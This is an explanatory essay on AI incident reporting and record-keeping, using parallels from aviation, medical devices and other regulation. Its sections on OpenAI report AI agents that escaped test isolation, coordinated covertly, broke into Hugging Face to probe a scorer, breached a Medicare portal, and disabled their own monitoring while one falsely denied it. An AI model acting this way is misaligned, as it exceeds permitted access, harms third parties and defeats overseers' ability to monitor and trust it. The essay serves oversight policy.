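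Airlines avoid much of the base-rate problem because they look for precursors, which are far more common than crashes. One precursor is an unstable approach, such as when the plane is too fast or too high shortly before landing. The Flight Safety Foundation has estimated that 3% to 4% of approaches are unstable. If 350 out of 10,000 approaches are unstable, a monitor with the same error rates as in the AI example would raise 315 true alarms and about 10 false ones.

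A 2014 crash shows what can happen when a precursor goes unnoticed. A Gulfstream business jet tried to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, with its flight controls locked, and all seven people on board died. A routine check before take-off would have revealed the locked controls. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the plane's recorded data and found that the pilots had not completed that check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs. The US business aviation association then analysed existing data from 143,756 business flights and found that crews had skipped at least part of the check on nearly 18% of them.

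Airlines introduced flight-data monitoring alongside better aircraft, training and warning systems, so it is hard to say how many accidents the monitoring has prevented. It also depends on engineers knowing what a safe flight looks like. AI developers have much less experience, but they can already name some plausible precursors to serious incidents, such as an agent getting around a restriction or using a password that nobody gave it. In 2026, OpenAI's staff saw events of this kind several weeks before a serious incident.

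### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of a capability evaluation. OpenAI was testing several models, including a research model it did not plan to release, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents in isolated environments, where they were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another. OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, gives the sequence of signals and responses.

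| Date in 2026 | Signal or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity | Responders traced it to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
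| 5 July | After an outage, another alert led responders to find that agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI had closed the weaknesses it knew about | It restarted its hacking evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
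| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored | The two companies compared evidence and linked their investigations |

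OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not know about the break-in for a week and that its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. The responders correctly linked it to agents that were using a message board and reaching parts of the network they shouldn't have. The evidence had been recorded, and the responders had read it and understood at least part of it, but OpenAI let the run continue. One likely reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so signs of hacking may have looked like a normal part of the test.

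On 5 July, OpenAI acted much more decisively, but it treated the problem mainly as a software flaw. The responders fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the evaluations two days later. By 8 July, agents had regained access to the internet and created a new message board. If those in charge had known what the other team had seen in May, they might have asked why the agents kept trying to get out.

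In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published alongside the technical report, OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, also reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI may also have received a more general warning months before the incident. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes New York Times reporting that two employees had emailed executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

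The base-rate problem can't explain why OpenAI missed the danger. The two outside organisations that later investigated found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board during the ExploitGym runs, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. If the total was 50,000, the monitor in the earlier example, with its 90% detection rate and 0.1% false-alarm rate, would have flagged about 1,080 of the agents on the message board and 49 of the others. Developers may therefore find it much easier to monitor their own high-risk tests than to search millions of customer sessions for a few dangerous ones.

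Hugging Face had a harder job because it did not know an evaluation was under way. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that it had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems, while thousands of failed attempts hid the successful one. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) adds that several layers of the company's security monitoring had produced signals, but the company did not connect them or raise their priority soon enough.

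Hugging Face still detected the intrusion within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model that sorts security alerts, and says that connecting those alerts eventually revealed the break-in. The agents had spread through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day.

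OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned its own network and did not point to Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection after it found the stored credentials and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. Neither company could identify both the attacker and the victim from its own logs, so making the connection depended on Hugging Face's decision to go public.

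Article 12 would not have required OpenAI to keep any of these logs, because it covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models under test. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Europe's rules may not apply at all to the internal model that OpenAI blames for the breach.

### What the retained records revealed

Investigators learned far more from the records afterwards than OpenAI's staff had at the time. They found that the agents' unauthorised activity had begun earlier than anyone had noticed. The first file that an agent is known to have left in the shared software service dated from 20 April, and the first request to other agents from 12 May. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, 91 days after the first file. Under a strict 90-day retention policy, the log entry for that file would have been deleted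 the day before.

OpenAI also reviewed its training records and found that, during one of the training runs behind the research model, the agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for forbidden shortcuts. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had also become more common. An airline would look for trends like these in its flight data. A developer that checked for such trends during training could have caught the problem before the hacking tests began.

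METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' messages and transcripts on OpenAI's premises. The terms of their access limited them mainly to the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

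The transcripts also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions, and Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the agents wanted to steal the test answers. METR, which could read the agents' written reasoning, found that they already knew how to produce the answers. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. They were wrong about the scorer, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

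OpenAI's records suggest why so many agents kept going. Of the 898 problems in the test, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI could respond by removing impossible problems or rewarding agents for stopping when they get stuck. An ordinary log of network connections would not have shown the link to unsolved problems.

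The reconstruction was difficult. Hugging Face relied partly on logs retrieved from another party's system, which the agents had been using as a base. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would normally take days. METR had even more to read, and gave much of the work to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Its data was also missing a small part of the relevant activity.

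Records are weaker evidence if the system they describe can alter them, so an independent party should hold them. In this case, however, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports no sign that the agents altered the original records behind the transcripts.

### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products would have detected the activity. In one product, for example, a second model reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on some of the transcripts afterwards, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating or deception. It had used them on many of its training runs, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than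 a day before the break-in.

This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the test was easier than it would have been in June. OpenAI also doesn't say how many false alarms the monitors would have raised.

Some of the public safeguards would have been less useful than they sound. OpenAI says that its filters for dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym. But the whole test consists of hacking, so the filters would presumably have flagged honest attempts too, and staff would have learned little from them. OpenAI has good reason to turn off these filters during capability evaluations, because a test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to do it. It could still have let the models attempt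 the problems and used a separate monitor to detect agents that left the test environment.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in training and evaluations if the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. Staff should now also pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was real, so this rule would have stopped the evaluation two weeks before the break-in if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe.

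## Incident reports and complaint files

OpenAI's alert of 27 June stayed inside the company. An incident report is meant to get such news to someone outside, such as a regulator who has heard something similar from another developer. For that to happen, someone has to notice an event and decide that it is reportable. The company usually makes that decision about its own product, often before it knows what went wrong. It then has to send the report, and the authority has to pick it out from the others and look for a pattern.

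Many reports start as entries in a complaint file, where a company records what customers say has gone wrong.

### Triggers and deadlines

California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines these incidents in the same way, but the Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets a main deadline of 72 hours. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has learned enough to reasonably believe one has, so it can't gain time by delaying its conclusion.

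The shared definition is narrow. In AGORA's copy of the California law, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer whose most dangerous model was stolen would not have to report the theft under this law until somebody was hurt as a result.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report such incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice adds specific deadlines. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, even if no one is injured. Article 73 requires reporting for high-risk systems, but in practice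 this duty won't apply until the postponed high-risk rules do.

| Duty | Deadline for the first report | Would it cover a dangerous capability found in a test, with nobody harmed? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No, though a summary of internal risks might mention it |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No, though a summary of internal risks might mention it |
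| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | No, but it belongs in the Model Report |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread violations of rights, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious incidents | No |

Suppose a developer's testers find that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. None of these rules would require an incident report. Large developers send California summaries of internal risks, normally every three months, but these might not cover a danger that depends on public access. The developer would have to publish a summary of the finding if it released the model, but if it shelved the model, the state might never hear about it. Another company could develop a model with the same capability a few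 months later.

A 2023 US executive order came closer to what this example needs by requiring developers of the most powerful models to share the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. While the order was in force, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a fuller system. A government coordinator would collect reports of dangerous capabilities from developers and outside researchers, then pass the important ones to agencies that could prepare. In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer finds that its model can hack before releasing it, and the government works with AI companies to use that ability to defend critical infrastructure.

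The experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed repeatedly complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. The researchers warn that vague definitions may lead companies afraid of being punished for silence to send the coordinator too many reports, and companies unsure whether the law protects them to send too few.

### How medical device reporting works

The US has required reports about medical devices for decades. A manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that harmed nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. When a problem needs urgent action to protect the public, the manufacturer has five working days. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

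The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE, and its staff search them for patterns. The agency warns that nobody can calculate a device's failure rate from the database. Many events go unreported, the reports don't show how many devices are in use, and a report is not proof that the device caused the harm. In 1986, before hospitals had to file reports, the US General Accounting Office estimated in *Medical Devices: Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting* that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals.

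Manufacturers' reports can also arrive too late to be an early warning. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (BMJ, 2025), Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues examined about 4.4 million manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% within 30 days, 4.5% in 31 to 180 days, and 9.1%, or about 400,000 reports, after more than 180 days. The remaining reports, about 15%, had missing or invalid dates.

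Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the FDA could probably fix much of the problem by pursuing a few companies. But the study covers only reports that manufacturers eventually sent, so it measures late reporting much better than failure to report. It also relies on the manufacturers' own dates for when they learned of each event.

Reports can also be misclassified. The FDA routinely reviews reports of deaths, but Lalani and colleagues estimated in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021 that 23% of the reports in which a patient had died were filed under another category, such as injury or malfunction. The FDA receives more than a million reports each year, so a misclassified death may not get individual attention.

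### Philips and the degrading foam

In June 2021, Philips recalled millions of breathing machines, including ventilators and devices for people with sleep apnoea, whose airways close while they sleep. The foam used to reduce the machines' noise could break down, and patients could inhale particles or chemicals from it.

FDA inspectors visited the company's plant in Murrysville, Pennsylvania, later that year. They found at least 14 tests, assessments or similar records, dated from April 2016 to January 2021, showing that Philips knew of possible problems with the foam or its emissions. A search of complaints from 2008 onwards for words such as "foam", "particles" and "black" returned more than 222,000 results. Many of these may have been about something else, because the words are common, but a manufacturer that already had worrying test results could have checked a sample.

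Very little of this reached the FDA. Between 2011 and April 2021, Philips submitted only 30 reports that it identified as related to the foam's breakdown, none involving an injury or death. From April 2021 to the end of 2023, the FDA received more than 116,000 reports, including 561 that mentioned a death. The recall prompted many people to come forward, and the reports do not establish that the foam killed anyone. But they show how much information can be missing from a database when a manufacturer decides its complaints are not reportable.

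ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported in 2023 that Philips had held back more than 3,700 complaints over 11 years. Philips said it had assessed complaints case by case. That approach may be part of the problem, because a few black specks in one patient's tube can look trivial even when the same specks in a thousand machines would suggest a defect. Philips had recorded the evidence but misjudged what to report. The FDA received only about three reports a year, so it could hardly have spotted a pattern.

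### The Post Office's known errors

The British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran many branches, had to make up any shortfall the system showed. Many phoned the helpline to say the figures were wrong. Over the next 16 years, British courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar crimes in cases that relied on Horizon data.

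Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, kept a Known Error Log. When its support engineers found a fault, they recorded the symptoms and how to deal with them, and colleagues who met the same fault used the entry to repair it. This was good record-keeping, but the people accused of stealing did not get to see the log.

Information about one fault was recorded the same year as a trial in which it could have been useful. In 2010, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed an error that had caused discrepancies in about 60 branches. The meeting notes included a warning that publicity could affect "ongoing legal cases" and give branches a reason to blame Horizon for future losses. That autumn, a jury convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster, who went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021.

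More than 500 sub-postmasters sued, and their lawyers asked for the log. The Post Office resisted, but the claimants' expert eventually analysed thousands of entries. In *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6: Horizon Issues)* (High Court, 2019), the judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that its original version was "not remotely robust".

Here the failure came after people had read and understood the records. Fujitsu's engineers knew about the faults but did not run the prosecutions, and people at the Post Office who knew enough to question the evidence let the cases continue. A duty to send the log to an independent authority might have helped, but only if it covered defects, because Fujitsu would have had nothing to report under a rule limited to physical harm.

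### OpenAI's published cases

AI developers have recently begun publishing cases in which their own agents misbehaved. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, but outsiders revealed some other cases. Researchers documented agents' activity since mid-May on DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits, and OpenAI had known about them for weeks before Reuters reported the story in September.

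OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". A regulator needs similar cases to find a pattern, although a company could reasonably leave them out to avoid repetition. The regulator would learn more from a second instance of the same behaviour on a different website than from another account of the first.

A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that agents had reached more websites than OpenAI had described. Some of the evidence was on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, which showed agents requesting one campus news page tens of thousands of times. Their requests had left a user's access key publicly readable.

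OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such incidents and began publishing a series of reports. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* counted 19 published cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The series is valuable, but OpenAI found the cases and decides which ones to publish. The count is therefore weak evidence of how often its agents misbehave, and it could rise because the company started looking harder.

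OpenAI has become faster at publishing incidents. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases that the company published on 20 October. On 3 October, an agent repairing some software turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a chat history, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. In the other case, discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program removed its monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it hadn't. Both cases were public within about two and a half weeks, compared with months for the events of May.

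The case with the false denial nearly meets SB 53's trigger for deceptive models, but the incident must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Engineers could reasonably disagree about whether to file a report based on those facts, and the law leaves that first decision to the developer.

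### The Medicare portal breach

The clearest record of a delayed warning about an AI agent comes from Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, so it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

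OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email.

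The whole process took 92 days:

- 54 days from the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it
- 29 days from that record to the email
- 9 days from the email to the Prime Minister's office

If a New York-style deadline had applied, it could have cut the middle delay from 29 days to three and the total to 66 days. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because nobody had noticed the break-in yet. Faster detection would have required OpenAI to search its logs sooner or Services Australia to notice the break-in on its own.

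Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. The government's own handling was not ideal either. OpenAI described the problem as a "security vulnerability", which is accurate but could easily be mistaken for a routine tip. An incident form with a box to indicate that an AI agent had already exploited the vulnerability might have reached senior staff sooner.

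### What California has learned so far

SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, but the public knows little about the reports filed under it. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anything about them until January 2027, when its first annual report of anonymised and combined information is due. New York's first is due a year later. Because the original reports are exempt from public-records requests, outsiders can't easily check whether a company that should have filed one did.

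State officials have said little beyond confirming that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. A lack of reports could mean either that companies were hiding incidents or that nothing had met the narrow definition.

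The state can also learn of incidents through a secure portal, linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. Outside researchers like those who documented the German wiki case could use it. However, the office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's, and New York's law makes the same distinction. This is an odd choice, given how often outsiders have found AI incidents.

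California's incident reporting rules seem likely to change. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now supports a stricter law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) includes a recommendation to expand incident reporting, after dozens of cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. More reports will also take more work to sort, and Singer and colleagues list how to handle incident information among the design choices California still has to make.

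### Harm and near misses as early warning

A rule that requires reports only after harm occurs provides no warning of the first disaster of its kind. Near misses, in which something dangerous happens but nobody gets hurt, can provide that warning. OpenAI itself calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot".

The US government set up a national system for reporting aviation incidents in 1976, after a fatal crash. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance to approach an airport near Washington, descended too early and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system to pass the warning to other airlines. Under the system created in 1976, pilots send confidential reports to NASA,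 which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much such reports can help. Suppose a fault causes 50 near misses, on average, for every serious accident, and people report 10% of them. The authority then receives five near-miss reports per accident. If the events occur independently at a steady rate, the chance that at least three reports arrive before the first accident is

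(5/6)^3 ≈ 0.58

If people reported half of the near misses, the chance would be (25/26)^3, or about 0.89. If the rule required reports only of harm, the authority would receive no reports before the first accident.

This assumes that someone recognises three similar reports as a pattern, which gets harder as the volume grows. Malfunctions made up about 65% of the device reports that Everhart and colleagues studied, or 2.9 million in a little over three years. If AI developers had to report every time an agent ignored an instruction, an authority could easily receive too many reports to spot the patterns. The malfunction rule for medical devices sets a reasonable limit by covering only malfunctions likely to cause serious harm if they recurred. A similar rule for AI would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack and might have covered the Medicare breach.

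Even a well-designed rule would mainly help detect dangers that first appear in minor incidents. Website break-ins by AI agents are one example, since agents that do this often take the same kinds of unauthorised steps in low-stakes tasks. A model's ability to help build a biological weapon may produce no near misses, so a coordinator like the one O'Brien and colleagues propose could warn about it only after someone had found it in a test.

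## Whether having to write things down changes behaviour

A duty to report near misses can also prevent some of them if it makes developers more careful. This works only if a company expects its records to matter later, but that expectation could also make it less willing to look for problems. There is little evidence yet on which effect is stronger in AI companies, but researchers have studied similar duties in factories, drug trials and operating theatres.

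### How a record can deter

Suppose a tester emails a manager that a new model can break into hospital networks. If somebody later uses the model to attack a hospital, the victims' lawyers could use the email to prove that the company knew. Courts often treat a company that knew of a danger more harshly than one that was merely careless, so the manager has a reason to fix the problem before release.

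SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading published statements about catastrophic risk. A manager who has read the tester's email therefore can't safely approve a report saying that the model poses no serious hacking risk.

Staff and outsiders can also hold a company to a written promise, especially a specific one. If a company has promised to stop development when a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability, an engineer can bring that up in a meeting and a journalist can ask about it. It is hard to prove that a company has broken a vaguer promise, such as one to "take safety seriously".

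A required document can also force managers to make a decision. Without that requirement, a release may go ahead because nobody objected. Coglianese and Nash (2006) use the term "management-based strategies" for rules aimed at a firm's internal planning. One of their examples is Responsible Care, a programme run by the US chemical industry's trade association. Managers must assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train employees and inform their neighbours, but the programme doesn't require a particular level of safety. SB 53 takes a similar approach with its safety frameworks.

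### The incentive not to look

The email could also teach the manager not to order the test next time. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 20% chance of causing an accident if the company releases it. After an accident, the company would pay $50 million if it hadn't known of the danger and $200 million if it had. A test would always reveal the danger, and fixing it would cost $10 million. The expected costs are:

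- Release without testing: 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = $1 million
- Test and release regardless: 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 = $4 million, plus the cost of the test
- Test and fix any danger: 0.1 × 10 = $1 million, plus the cost of the test

A company that cared only about money would skip the test. If courts also charged $200 million for an accident with an untested model, releasing without testing would cost $4 million on average, so testing and fixing would be cheaper as long as the test cost less than $3 million. Record-keeping duties therefore work better alongside a duty to test, like the one in Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

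SB 53 is weaker here because it exempts false statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that has barely tested its model could sincerely say that it knows of no danger, and a court would have to decide whether the statement was reasonable.

Some companies look for problems but are careful about what they write down. In his 2024 ruling in the US government's search antitrust case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta criticised how far the company had gone to avoid creating a paper trail. Google had trained its employees for years to avoid words that might interest antitrust lawyers. An AI developer could similarly ask its testers to write "further work may be useful" instead of "this model is dangerous".

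### Factories that had to plan

The best evidence that planning duties can work comes from rules on factory pollution. In the 1990s, 14 US states required manufacturing plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. The states didn't tell the plants how much to cut or what equipment to use.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants that had to write plans for reducing pollution with plants that didn't. The study used several years of data on just over 31,000 plants from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which large plants must report their annual releases of certain chemicals. The regulated plants reduced their total releases by more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Stavins and Miller put the difference at 30% in *Regulating Pollution Through Information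 Disclosure*, their final report on the research project that produced the study.

Publicity alone can't explain the difference, because plants without a planning duty also had to report to the inventory. The same project found no evidence that this reporting led chlorine makers to adopt cleaner technology. Requiring managers to make a plan may therefore have had more effect than requiring them to publish a number, though some states also required extra disclosure.

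The states didn't adopt these rules at random. Residents who elect politicians who pass pollution laws may also put more pressure on local factories. The researchers adjusted for residents' environmental preferences, other regulations and differences between plants, but such adjustments are rarely complete.

A more serious problem is that the plants reported their own releases, and only for chemicals they used in more than a certain quantity. Stavins and Miller describe an imaginary plant that releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals. The next year it releases 495 pounds of one and uses slightly less of the other, so its use of the second chemical falls below the reporting threshold. Its reported releases fall from 1,000 pounds to 495, although its real releases may have fallen by only a few pounds. In Massachusetts, up to 40% of the reported decline may have come from plants dropping below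 the thresholds. This figure is an upper bound because it assumes these plants kept releasing as much as they last reported.

This would exaggerate Bennear's result only if regulated plants dropped below the thresholds more often than other plants. They may have done so if dropping below the thresholds also freed them from planning. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* adds that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures.

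A developer could stay under the threshold in AI laws by training a model with slightly less than 10^26 operations, much as an employer can avoid New York City's hiring-algorithm law by deciding that its software isn't covered.

### Heart trials that had to name their outcome

A drug trial may measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and dozens of other outcomes. If researchers can choose which outcome to emphasise after they have seen the data, they have a good chance of finding one that makes the drug look effective. Trial registration makes this harder because researchers have to declare their main outcome in a public database, ClinicalTrials.gov.

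*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials were registered before publication, and all the later ones were.

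Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. Without registration, their researchers might have presented that benefit as the main result. Between 12 and 14 trials (48% to 56%) could then have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate.

Registration may not be the whole explanation, because routine heart care has also improved, which leaves new treatments less room to help, and the institute became more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin found that the use of placebos had hardly changed, so tougher comparisons probably weren't responsible, but they say their study can't prove cause and effect. Registration coincided exactly with the change of period, so nobody can separate its effect from those of other changes around 2000.

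The trials' start dates are another reason for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the register opened to the public, so their researchers can't have registered them until the work was under way. Many had probably chosen a main outcome in their original plans. Registration could still have stopped them from quietly changing that outcome before publication, but it can't have affected how they designed the trials.

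### Surgical checklists in Ontario

Paperwork had much less effect in operating theatres in Ontario, Canada. In 2009, a widely publicised study reported that deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of surgical patients after hospitals adopted a 19-item World Health Organization safety checklist. Surgical teams use such lists to confirm basic facts, such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. Ontario soon required its hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist.

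Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared results at 101 hospitals over three months before and three months after each introduced its checklist. The periods covered 109,341 and 106,370 operations. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, even though hospitals across the province reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from July 2010.

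In the study, the odds of death were 9% lower after the checklists were introduced, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% lower to 3% higher. A modest benefit is therefore quite possible, but the result rules out anything like the halving that the 2009 study reported.

Staff may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations. A hospital employee, often a nurse, decided whether the team had completed the list. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert, doubted the hospitals' figures in an editorial described in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist for only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients with complete checklists, but teams may have skipped items more often in emergencies, when patients were already in greater danger.

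Checklists may also never have worked as well as people hoped. The 2009 study had no control group, and the staff knew researchers were watching. Most of the other studies that found large effects combined the checklist with team training, which Ontario didn't require.

### A fixed claim and an outcome that others can check

The trial researchers had to commit to a specific claim in advance, and anyone could compare it with the published result. The factories had to set goals, and regulators and neighbours could compare their reported releases across plants and years. Ontario's hospitals published only their own staff's judgement of whether they had followed a procedure.

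Three studies from different fields can't prove that these features made the difference, and the factories' figures were only partly checkable. The pattern is plausible, though, because a false claim is riskier when someone else can expose it. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, factories polluted less once they no longer chose and paid their own auditors, which also suggests that independent checks matter.

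Planning rules have another attraction for AI. According to Stavins and Miller, they are most useful when companies differ greatly, the risk is uncertain and hard to measure, and a regulator would need a lot of information to write detailed rules. All of this is true of frontier AI. But Stavins and Miller also expect planning rules to work well only if putting more effort into managing a risk greatly reduces it. A manufacturer that reviews its use of a solvent can usually find a way to use less, whereas an AI developer could plan carefully and still not discover what its model can do.

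The closest AI equivalent to registering a trial would be for a developer to publish, before it runs a test, the score that would stop a release. Safety frameworks do some of this by setting thresholds. Outsiders can often check whether a developer has published a promised assessment, but usually not whether the testers tried hard to find dangerous capabilities.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

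California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation of SB 53, depending on the severity of the violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident and failing to follow the developer's own framework. Under New York's RAISE Act, the limit will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

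Employees are often the only people who can tell that a document is false. SB 53 forbids a developer from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities or a manager that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must provide monthly updates on their response.

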